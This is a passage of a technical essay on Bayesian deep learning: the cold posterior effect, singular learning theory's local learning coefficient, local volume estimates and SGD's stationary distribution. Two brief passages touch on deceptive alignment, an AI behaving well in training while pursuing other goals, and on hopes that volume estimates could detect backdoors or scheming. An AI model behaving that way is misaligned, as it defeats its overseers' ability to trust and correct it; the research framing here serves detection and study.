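| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% |

The lower temperature was better by about four points with augmentation but worse without it. Augmentation also explains much of the reversal against SGD. Between the two studies, the posterior's accuracy at $T=1$ rose only from 88.2% to 89.6%, while SGD's fell from 92.2% to 83.4%. The networks and training sets were not identical, but most of the change was clearly in SGD's accuracy.

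Data augmentation can't explain the effect on the film reviews, since neither study augmented them. Izmailov and colleagues ran the earlier code with its default settings and obtained 85.5% at $T=1$, while the original study reported about 81%. The sampler's settings may therefore have caused part of the effect.

Even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is exact only in the limit of infinitely long runs. Izmailov and colleagues found that their separate runs mostly agreed on predictions but had clearly not covered the same regions of weight space. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) shows that the same runs differ in accuracy by up to 8% on corrupted images. The result of Izmailov and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that a posterior sampler can do well at $T=1$, but weaker evidence about the true posterior's precise predictions.

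### Augmentation and the number of examples

Data augmentation in the 2020 experiments randomly flipped images and shifted them by up to four pixels in each direction. This gives $2\times9\times9=162$ versions of each image, but the likelihood gives them the combined weight of one example. If the extra versions carry some independent information, the posterior gives the data too little weight, and a lower temperature compensates.

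The right weight for each image is unclear. Some earlier researchers counted each image five or ten times. Noci and colleagues point out that 162 times would be far too many, because the altered versions of an image are not independent, and they regard the proper treatment as an open problem. Wenzel and colleagues modelled the random alteration as a hidden variable, and their analysis suggests that each image should still count once.

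Noci and colleagues found that augmentation is sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary, so it cannot be the only cause. In Wenzel and colleagues' test without augmentation or batch normalization, cooling raised accuracy slightly, from 87.1% to 87.8%, and left the cross-entropy about the same. The effect may also depend on the architecture, as it did in work from 2022 cited in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026).

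### Curated labels

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) attributes the cold posterior effect mainly to the likelihood. The creators of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one. The remaining labels are therefore more reliable than the usual likelihood implies.

In Aitchison's model, $S$ people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps the image only if they all agree. If a network assigns probability $p$ to one person choosing a label, the probability that all $S$ people choose it is $p^S$. This is likelihood tempering with $T=1/S$. If one weight setting assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label and another assigns 0.6, a single label favours the first setting by odds of 1.5 to 1, and four agreeing labels favour it by about 5 to 1.

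The match is only approximate because a complete likelihood would also include the discarded images. In simulations with a Gaussian process, the best temperature fell roughly as $1/S$. When Aitchison also tested the same kind of model on ambiguous points, the best temperature stayed near 1. According to this theory, cooling therefore helps partly because the test data were selected in the same way as the training data.

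Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 labels each. He made one dataset from the images whose labels agreed most and another from randomly chosen images. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated images, but by only about 20% on the random ones. In another experiment, adding noise to the labels removed the effect and eventually reversed it.

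He also trained on CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each, and the effect almost disappeared. This result doesn't distinguish his explanation from any other in which the usual posterior gives the data too little weight. If 50 people agree on an image and the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of their labels, the result is $p^{50}$, the same as one label gives at $T=1/50$.

Noci and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against curation as a general explanation. They could produce the effect by curating data artificially, but did not find it in a real curated dataset. A model can also overestimate noise without curation. In the single-weight example, suppose the measurement noise has variance 1/4 but the model assumes 1. Tempering the likelihood at $T=1/4$ then gives exactly the correct posterior. Noci and colleagues cite a similar result by Adlam and colleagues for Gaussian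 process regression. The posterior in that case has an exact formula, so the effect can occur without sampling error.

### The weight prior

A poor prior could have a similar effect, because large networks have too many weights for the data to override it everywhere. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from their prior, each network assigned nearly all images to a few classes, which they considered a serious defect. But a preference for nearly constant functions is also part of the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues use to explain generalization, so the draws alone do not show that the prior is harmful.

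Other experiments test the prior's role more directly. Wenzel and colleagues found that fully connected networks needed lower temperatures as they grew deeper or wider. Noci and colleagues varied the number of training examples $n$. The log-likelihood has $n$ terms and the log-prior only one, so a bad prior should do more damage when $n$ is small. If curation were the cause, the required temperature should be the same at every $n$. They report that this experiment strongly links the effect to the prior.

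Attempts to remove the cold posterior effect by changing the prior have had mixed results. Wenzel and colleagues changed the prior's variance, but the effect remained. According to Noci and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues reduced it in fully connected networks and removed it in convolutional ones by using priors that allow more large weights. Priors with correlated weights improved convolutional networks but did not seem to reduce the effect. The prior mattered little in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments. Three types of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews, and the Bayesian networks did better than SGD at every prior variance they tried.

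*Priors Matter* (2025) applied Bayesian neural networks to Q-learning, a task without human labels in which an agent learns the value of each action from its own experience. In tests at five temperatures, with 50 runs each, agents clearly performed better on a set of simple video games at lower temperatures. Human curation cannot explain this result, although overestimated noise still could. The paper also cites a proof that tempering does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample. Q-learning agents start with very little data, so the large-sample condition fails early in training.

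### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) connects these explanations by proving that a cold posterior effect can occur only if the ordinary posterior underfits. A wrong prior or likelihood is therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect.

A quadratic approximation shows how temperature controls the fit. Suppose the total loss has curvature $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and the prior variance is $s^2$. Under full tempering, the variance in that direction is $T/(\lambda_i+1/s^2)$, and the average loss exceeds the loss at the posterior's peak by

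$$\frac{T}{2}\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+1/s^2}.$$

Each direction that the data determine much better than the prior does adds about $T/2$ to the total excess loss. With 10,000 such directions and 50,000 examples, the excess is about 0.1 nats per example at $T=1$ and 0.01 at $T=0.1$. Whether an excess of 0.1 nats is a problem depends on how noisy the labels are.

Undercounted images, reliable labels and a prior that pulls the weights away from good solutions can each cause the underfitting, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Noci and colleagues reproduced the cold posterior effect separately with augmentation, with curation and with a bad prior, and concluded that it probably has no single cause and no simple fix.

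### Whether the temperature describes training

Temperature is a single number, so it is as simple as a correction can be, but we must also be able to specify a natural correction before training. Researchers usually choose the temperature by how well the trained networks predict held-out data. The choice also doesn't transfer reliably between settings. For the same network and images, removing augmentation reversed the ranking of $T=0.1$ and $T=1$.

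Aitchison's theory gives an approximate temperature in advance if one knows how many people checked each label. *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a more general method, which maps the posterior with the Wang–Landau algorithm and selects the temperature at which the system shows signs of a phase transition. This would set the temperature from the model and the data, but the algorithm is already slow on small neural networks.

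Both methods derive the temperature from the statistical model, without reference to SGD. Wenzel and colleagues objected to reading a cold posterior as an ordinary posterior with a different likelihood, because the new probabilities don't add up to one. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01 at $T=1/2$. Wenzel and colleagues considered it un-Bayesian to assign the missing 0.18 to an extra outcome that can never occur. In Aitchison's model, 0.18 is the probability that two labellers disagree, so the extra outcome has a meaning and the temperature describes how people collected the data.

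A temperature that describes SGD should instead make the posterior resemble the distribution of trained networks. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, the average over 50 SGD networks chose the same label as the $T=1$ posterior on 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, while separate runs of the posterior sampler agreed with each other on 94.0%. Averaging hides larger differences between individual SGD networks and individual posterior samples. On MNIST images with strong added noise, a single SGD network classified nearly 60% correctly, compared with about 20% for a single posterior sample. Lowering the temperature to $10^{-3}$ closed this gap, so cooling made the samples more like trained networks in this respect.

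Wenzel and colleagues' low-temperature results are harder to interpret this way. With constant step sizes and no rescaling of the weights, their sampler at $T=0$ is exactly SGD with momentum. Batch noise remains, and its effective temperature depends on the step size and batch size. The method therefore guarantees some similarity between the sampler at $T=10^{-4}$ and SGD.

Tempering also has no effect on the likelihood used in guess and check, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. Only the prior can change, and the result depends on whether one tempers the distribution over weights or over functions. Suppose function A occupies 10 units of weight volume at density 1, and function B occupies 1 unit at density 5. Their unnormalized probabilities are 10 and 5. At $T=1/2$, tempering the distribution over functions squares these to 100 and 25, which strengthens the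 preference for A. Tempering the distribution over weights squares only the densities and gives 10 and 25, so B becomes more probable. A cold posterior over weights can therefore weaken the preference for large volumes that the volume hypothesis relies on.

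## Measuring the probability mass around one trained network

The Wang–Landau algorithm and guess and check measure totals over all solutions and work only on small problems. Two other methods examine the region of weights around a single trained network. The learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, describes how quickly the volume of that region shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. Local volume estimates the region's prior probability.

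### Why the number of weights is the wrong penalty

In classical statistics, a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples has a free energy at $T=1$ of approximately

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w^*)+\frac{d}{2}\log n ,$$

where $w^*$ is the best weight setting and $L_n$ the average loss. The second term is a penalty for complexity. It arises because the loss near $w^*$ is shaped like a bowl. If the average loss rises as $\tfrac12au^2$ when the weights move a distance $u$ in some direction, the posterior allows movements of about $1/\sqrt{na}$. Each of the $d$ directions therefore multiplies the posterior volume by a factor proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, which adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to the free energy.

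The derivation fails for a direction in which changing the weights doesn't change the function. In that direction, $a$ is zero, and the posterior stays as wide as the prior no matter how many training examples there are. Neural networks have many of these directions. For example, changing a neuron's incoming weights has no effect when its outgoing weights are all zero.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions to first order. Other models are singular, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, also a mathematician, gives the simple example of a loss with ten parameters that is locally a sum of only eight squares. The loss doesn't change along the other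 two directions, so the penalty is $\tfrac82\log n$ instead of $\tfrac{10}2\log n$.

The number of free directions depends on the weights, so subtracting one fixed number for all solutions does not recover the classical formula. For example, a neuron's incoming weights are free only while its outgoing weights are zero. Where several flat sets cross, counting free directions does not work at all.

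### A flatter solution against a more accurate one

Watanabe proved that the free energy of a singular model has the form

$$F_n=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $d/2$ in a regular model and can be much smaller in a singular one. The multiplicity $m$ is a positive whole number and usually matters little. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to the neighbourhood of one local minimum, which gives each trained network its own coefficient. This makes the theory more practical because one rarely has access to a global minimum, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out.

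The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only as its logarithm. A flatter solution with a slightly higher loss can therefore win while there are few examples. Suppose solution A has an average loss of 0.50 and $\lambda=10$, while B has a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda=30$. These are their free energies without the smaller terms:

| Examples | Solution A | Solution B | Lower free energy |
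|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 697 | A, by 128 |
| 19,800 | 9,999 | 9,999 | equal |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,345 | B, by 770 |

With 1,000 examples, A is $e^{128}$ times as probable as B under the posterior, although B fits better. B becomes more probable at about 19,800 examples. Murfet describes Bayesian learning in singular models as a series of such jumps, in which the posterior shifts to a more complex but more accurate solution.

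The formula alone does not show that these jumps happen in practice, because the terms it omits could hide them. Murfet says that he and his colleagues have seen them in toy systems, and something similar in transformers with about three million parameters. But what they saw in the transformers was stages in training by gradient descent, and he says the step from Bayesian learning to training is theoretically unjustified so far. Lau and colleagues also say it is unclear how reasonable one of the theorem's technical conditions is for real data.

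### Two losses on a square

The learning coefficient is easiest to see as an exponent. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

Suppose the loss is $x^2+y^2$, where the parameters $x$ and $y$ each lie between $-1$ and 1. The points with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt\epsilon$ and area $\pi\epsilon$. The exponent of $\epsilon$ is 1, so $\lambda=1$, half the number of parameters. At $\epsilon=0.0001$ the area is about 0.0003.

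If the loss is $x^2y^2$, it is zero along both axes, and the points with loss below $\epsilon$ satisfy $|xy|<\delta$ with $\delta=\sqrt\epsilon$. In the quarter where both parameters are positive, every $y$ is allowed when $x<\delta$, which contributes an area of $\delta$. For larger $x$, $y$ has to be below $\delta/x$, which contributes $\int_\delta^1(\delta/x)\,dx=\delta\log(1/\delta)$. The four quarters together give

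$$V(\epsilon)=4\sqrt\epsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\Big).$$

At $\epsilon=0.0001$ this is about 0.22, roughly 700 times the area of the disc. The exponent of $\epsilon$ is 1/2 and there is one logarithmic factor, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. The logarithm comes from the origin, where the two axes cross. Around any other point on an axis, the loss is an ordinary valley with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.

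These volumes determine the free energy. The posterior barely discounts weights with an excess loss well below $1/n$ and nearly eliminates those with an excess loss far above it. The posterior mass near the minimum is therefore roughly $V(1/n)$ times $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$, and taking its negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula.

For a loss that is a product of powers, Lau and colleagues give a rule that avoids the integral. If the loss is $u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots$ and the volume element is $|u_1|^{h_1}|u_2|^{h_2}\cdots$ times a smooth positive factor, then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain it. For $x^2y^2$, both coordinates give 1/2, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. The sum $x^2+y^2$ first needs new coordinates, $x=u$ and $y=uv$. The loss becomes $u^2(1+v^2)$ and the volume element $|u|\,du\,dv$, so $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$. A theorem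 from algebraic geometry guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for a very wide class of losses, but finding them is hard. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) says that each model generally needs its own analysis, and derives only an upper bound even for three-layer networks.

The coefficient $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates on the weights. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which alters $c$ but not the exponent. The energy of a Gibbs measure can change with the coordinates, as the example of a weight and its logarithm showed. However, $\lambda$ describes only the limit as $\epsilon \to 0$. In the second example, the area at $\epsilon=0.0001$ shrinks as if the exponent were 0.41, and at $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ the apparent exponent is still only 0.45.

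### Simple does not mean short

If $m=1$, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved. But these bits locate a solution within one architecture, whereas Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, involves no architecture.

Lau and colleagues construct a model in which the two disagree. It has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and computes

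$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ is a very simple function and $f_2$ a random lookup table. Suppose the average squared difference between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 1. Near $w=0$ the squared distance from $f_2$ is $w^{16}$, which gives $\lambda=1/16$. Near $w=1$ the squared distance from $f_1$ is about $64(1-w)^2$, which gives $\lambda=1/2$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the lookup table occupies 56% of the interval and the simple function about 0.13%.

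For this reason, a preference for low $\lambda$ cannot by itself explain why neural networks prefer simple functions. Lau and colleagues accept Joar Skalse's criticism that such an explanation would be circular, since $\lambda$ only restates which functions the model can easily represent. They suspect that realistic networks differ from their contrived model because the weights work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. If so, $\lambda$ might track complexity independently of the architecture, but nobody has proved this.

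In Murfet's second example, the solutions are programs. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that runs whatever program is written on its tape. Murfet lets the machine misread a given symbol of the program with a small probability $\epsilon$ each time it reads that symbol. These error probabilities serve as the weights, and the exact program is the point where they are all zero. In this setting, the loss behaves like the squared error in the output probabilities.

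If one misreading is enough to make the output wrong, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to $\epsilon$, so the loss grows as $\epsilon^2$ and the symbol adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. Murfet proves that the symbol adds at most $1/(s+2)$ if the program still gives the right output after any $s$ misreadings of it.

For example, suppose one program consults a symbol once, and a second runs the first three times and outputs the most common answer. If the first fails with probability $\epsilon=0.01$, the second fails with probability $3\epsilon^2-2\epsilon^3$, or about 0.0003, because at least two runs must go wrong. The second program's loss grows as $\epsilon^4$, so the symbol adds 1/4, which is within Murfet's limit of 1/3 for $s=1$.

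The voting program can have higher posterior probability even though it is longer. If 100 symbols each add 1/2, the plain program has $\lambda=50$. Suppose the vote reduces each contribution to 1/4 but needs ten more symbols, which are unprotected and add 1/2 each. The voting program then has $\lambda=25+5=30$. At equal loss and with 1,000 examples, the difference of 20 favors the voting program by $20\ln 1000\approx 138$ nats.

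This result concerns Bayesian learning, and Murfet says its relation to network training is not yet understood. He suggests backup heads as a possible example in trained networks. These are parts of a language model that take over a task when researchers remove the part that normally performs it.

He also says that a better understanding of these biases might help with the question of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. One argument might judge the probability of deceptive alignment by counting short programs, and another by comparing posterior volumes. If error correction lowers the coefficient, these two measures can rank the same pair of systems differently.

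### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Since exact coefficients are out of reach for most networks, Lau and colleagues estimate them by sampling near the trained weights $w^*$ from the Gibbs measure

$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The second term acts like a spring that holds the samples near $w^*$, and $\gamma$ is its strength. The estimate is the average rise in loss, suitably scaled:

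$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\langle L_n(w)\rangle-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The scaling follows from the volume law. If the volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the partition function at inverse temperature $t=n\beta$ is proportional to $t^{-\lambda}$, with loss measured from its minimum. The average excess loss is minus the derivative of the log partition function with respect to $t$, which is $\lambda/t$. Multiplying by $t$ gives $\lambda$. With 50,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 4,620, so an average rise of 0.02 would mean a coefficient of about 92.

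To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use Langevin dynamics with gradients estimated on random batches. The user has to choose the step size, the strength of the spring, the number of steps and how many early steps to discard. A weak spring lets the samples wander into a different region. A strong one hides directions that the data constrain only weakly. For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, the expected estimate is

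$$\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma},$$

so a direction counts for about 1/2 if its curvature is far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ and for almost nothing if it is far below.

Good sampler settings differ between tasks. In the five experiments of *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step sizes that kept the sampler stable ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common check, which is to try many step sizes and look for a range where the estimate hardly changes. Other settings matter less. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) found that batch size had a negligible effect in small transformers trained on regression tasks.

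The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Miki Aoyagi had derived their coefficients exactly, and the estimates of Lau and colleagues matched her values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. Using batches removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased, but *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that, on a small ReLU network, the batched estimates agreed with those from a slower standard sampler for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

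For ordinary networks there is no exact value to compare with, so Lau and colleagues interpret only differences between similar networks. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and higher test accuracy. The posterior doesn't depend on these settings, so the shift towards lower coefficients is part of the correction.

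Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured a related quantity without sampling near one network. If $\log Z$ contains the term $-\lambda\log n$, the average test loss exceeds its limit by about $\lambda/n$, so one can estimate $\lambda$ from how fast the test loss falls with more data. They trained 100 networks at each of about 15 dataset sizes and differentiated the resulting curve.

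| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| Fully connected, 100 hidden neurons | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |

Each value is less than 2% of the number of weights, compared with 50% for a regular model. The uncertainties for the two MNIST networks are almost as large as the values. The method also uses trained networks where the theory requires posterior samples, so it measures the behaviour of training and the posterior together.

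### The estimates in a large language model

Researchers have since applied the sampling method to language models with billions of parameters. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites several validations of the method, including one by Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025). Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested it more critically in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They had Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They changed the weights of one component at a time, covering all 144 components.

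With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the spring was strong enough to prevent this, the samples simply followed the spring's own Gaussian and carried almost no information from the data. The standard estimate therefore did not describe the region around the trained weights where the model still behaves as trained.

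Ji and colleagues then restricted the samples to weights that leave the predictions nearly unchanged. In that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so they could calculate the estimate from the curvatures. The estimate never reached a plateau, and over a wide range it grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in the inverse temperature. The curvatures in this model extend down to tiny values without a gap, so each lower temperature brings more directions over the threshold. Any reported estimate therefore has to come with its temperature.

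The estimates still ranked the components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text that contains brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues tested one model on one artificial task, so the problem may be less severe elsewhere. Comparisons between small networks with the same settings are also less affected, because they don't rely on the absolute value.

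### Local volume

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose try to measure the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. They start from a trained network, the anchor, and define a neighbourhood of every weight setting reachable from it in a straight line without the behaviour changing too much. They measure this change by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the anchor and those of the altered network, which requires no labels, and usually limit it to 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that random initialization lands in this neighbourhood.

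To estimate the ordinary volume for a network with $N$ weights, the method picks random directions $u$ and finds the distance $r(u)$ at which the divergence reaches the limit. The volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^N$. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use a version weighted by the Gaussian used to initialize the weights, because directions with no effect would make the ordinary volume infinite.

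The average is correct in principle but hopeless to estimate directly. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much. Nearly all of the volume comes from extremely rare directions that no feasible sample will contain, so the estimate is almost always far too low. Large overestimates are rare because, by Markov's inequality, the probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ or more is at most $10^{-m}$.

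The error can be very large. Suppose half of an ellipsoid's semi-axes have length 1 and the other half have length 10. A ball of the same volume has a radius of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, the geometric mean of the semi-axes. But in high dimensions, the ellipsoid's radius in nearly every random direction is about 1.41, because the short semi-axes limit it. With 4,810 weights, the size of the smallest network in the experiments, the estimate would be too low by about 1,690 orders of magnitude.

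Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by importance sampling. They stretch the random directions towards those in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then divide by a factor that compensates for the stretching. For a perfect ellipsoid, the right stretch would give the exact volume every time. In large networks, they base the stretch on Adam's running averages of the squared gradients, which are already available from training. Overestimates are so improbable that the stretch giving the larger estimate is nearly always the better one. In the smallest network, they were surprised to find that the diagonal of the curvature matrix worked much better than the full matrix.

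Pythia-31M, a small language model, has an estimated local volume of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits for each of its roughly 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits or fewer that computers usually use to store a weight. The true volume may be far larger than the estimate, or training may have moved the weights far into the tails of the initial Gaussian. The estimate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

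When Scherlis and Belrose changed the limit $\epsilon$ on the divergence, the volume of Pythia-31M grew roughly as $\epsilon^{N/2}$, as in a regular model. They suspect that this is because they used the divergence instead of the loss, or because of the Gaussian. The method itself may also contribute, because the divergence grows quadratically along almost any single direction. The distance $r$ at which it reaches $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, and $r^N$ to $\epsilon^{N/2}$, even if many of the axes are flat.

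### Overfitted networks and the course of training

The main experiment compared two versions of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally. The other was trained with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalized worse. This "poisoned" network had the smaller local volume, whether or not the estimate used importance sampling. The difference also appeared on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

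For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on new images became clearly worse. In Pythia-31M, the volume dropped quickly at first and then fell smoothly for the rest of training. Both results make sense if the negative logarithm of the volume measures how much a network has learned, including what it has memorized. Scherlis and Belrose hope such estimates could eventually help detect backdoors or scheming in AI models.

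A weakness of the comparison is that lower bounds on two volumes do not show which volume is larger. The poisoned network's volume could be underestimated by more if its neighbourhood is more elongated. The two versions of the estimator agree, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A larger neighbourhood around one good network also does not show that good networks have the larger total volume.

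Scherlis and Belrose also state exactly what a comparison of volumes leaves out. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions with equally low training loss, $\mu_0$ the distribution of the initial weights and $f$ the factor by which training has changed the density at each point. Then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{\langle f\rangle_A}{\langle f\rangle_B},$$

where $\langle f\rangle_A$ is the average of $f$ over $A$. The first term gives the odds under the posterior, and the second is the correction. They expect the first to be larger for suitable regions, which still allows an enormous correction. If $A$ has prior probability $10^{-1000}$ and $B$ has $10^{-1100}$, training could favour $B$ by a factor of $10^{50}$ and still end in $A$ almost every time.

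Their experiments measure only the first term. For the second, they propose estimating the prior probability of all the starting points from which training reaches a given behaviour, perhaps using the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights.

The correction cannot be constant inside a single basin. On a quadratic loss without noise, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights in a direction of curvature $h$ by a factor of $e^{-ht}$ after time $t$. For curvatures of 1 and 4 at $t=1$, the spreads differ by a factor of 20, while in a posterior that the data dominate they would differ by a factor of 2. The noise in SGD does not restore the posterior, because it is stronger in directions of higher curvature.

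## Gradient noise and the stationary distribution of SGD

In a common account, SGD samples from a Gibbs measure whose energy is the training loss and whose temperature is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The loss, step size and batch size would then determine the whole distribution of trained networks. The derivation requires gradient noise to be equally strong in every direction and at every weight setting.

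### From random batches to a temperature

Let $L(w)$ be the loss averaged over $n$ examples and $g_i(w)$ the gradient of the loss on example $i$. At each step, SGD averages the gradients of $b$ random examples and moves the weights by $-\eta$ times this average, where $\eta$ is the step size. The average equals the true gradient $\nabla L$ plus a random error. If SGD draws the examples with replacement, the error has mean zero and covariance $C(w)/b$, where

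$$C(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^{\top}-\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}.$$

Take $k$ steps so small that $\nabla L$ and $C$ hardly change along the way. The true gradient moves the weights by $-\eta k\nabla L$. The errors are independent, so their covariances add up to $\eta^2kC/b$. If we measure time as $t=\eta k$, the weights move by $-t\nabla L$ on average, with covariance $t\eta C/b$. A sum of many small errors is close to Gaussian, and in the limit of small steps the path becomes a diffusion:

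$$dw=-\nabla L(w)\,dt+\sqrt{2T\,C(w)}\,dB_t,\qquad T=\frac{\eta}{2b}.$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix everywhere, this is the Langevin equation, and its stationary density is proportional to $e^{-L/T}$. Doubling the step size or halving the batch size then doubles the temperature $T$.

The approximation is easy to check for a single weight. Suppose SGD estimates the average of $n$ measurements $x_i$ with variance 1, using the loss $(w-x_i)^2/2$. The gradient is $w-x_i$, so its variance is 1 at every $w$, and the diffusion predicts a Gaussian of variance $T=\eta/2b$. In SGD itself, each step multiplies the deviation from the average by $1-\eta$ and adds an error of variance $\eta^2/b$, so the stationary variance is $\eta/(b(2-\eta))$. For $\eta=0.1$ and $b=10$, this is 0.00526, compared with 0.005 from the diffusion. The difference comes from the finite step size.

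With a flat prior and $n$ measurements whose noise has variance 1, the posterior has variance $1/n$. SGD with batch size $b$ reproduces this posterior almost exactly if the learning rate is $\eta=2b/n$, which is 0.02 for a thousand measurements and batches of ten.

### Matching the posterior near one minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, turned this into a practical method. They run SGD with a constant step size and choose the settings that bring its stationary distribution closest to the posterior. Their analysis makes four assumptions: the batch noise is Gaussian, its covariance is constant near the minimum, the steps are small enough for the diffusion limit, and the loss is a quadratic bowl $\tfrac12w^{\top}Aw$ that curves upwards in every direction. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$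 solves

$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{b}\,C .$$

With a flat prior, the posterior covariance is $A^{-1}/n$. Substituting this for $\Sigma$ makes the left-hand side $2/n$ times the identity matrix, so plain SGD matches the posterior only if its noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. For other noise, we can only tune the step size to make the match as close as possible. Mandt and colleagues show that momentum only rescales $\Sigma$, so it doesn't correct the shape.

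SGD's stationary distribution can differ greatly from the posterior. When a statistical model describes its data correctly, $C$ and $A$ are equal at the optimum, since both equal the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions depend on each weight. Then $\Sigma$ is $T$ times the identity. If the curvatures are 1 and 4, the posterior is twice as wide in the first direction as in the second, but SGD spreads equally far in both because the stronger noise in the steep direction exactly offsets the stronger pull towards the minimum. Written as a Gibbs measure at temperature $T$, the stationary distribution has energy $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, which does not depend on the curvature.

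Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, report that the covariance of the gradient noise had nearly the same shape as the Fisher matrix in every configuration they tested. Its size did not match the factor $\eta/b$ they had assumed, which is unsurprising because the covariance of a batch gradient at given weights doesn't depend on the step size $\eta$.

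### The noise scale and the best batch size

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the temperature to explain why small batches often generalize better than large ones. They start from the marginal likelihood, which they call the evidence. Near a minimum $w_0$ with curvatures $\lambda_i$, and with a Gaussian prior of inverse variance $\lambda$, its negative logarithm is approximately

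$$\mathcal C(w_0)+\tfrac12\sum_i\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda},$$

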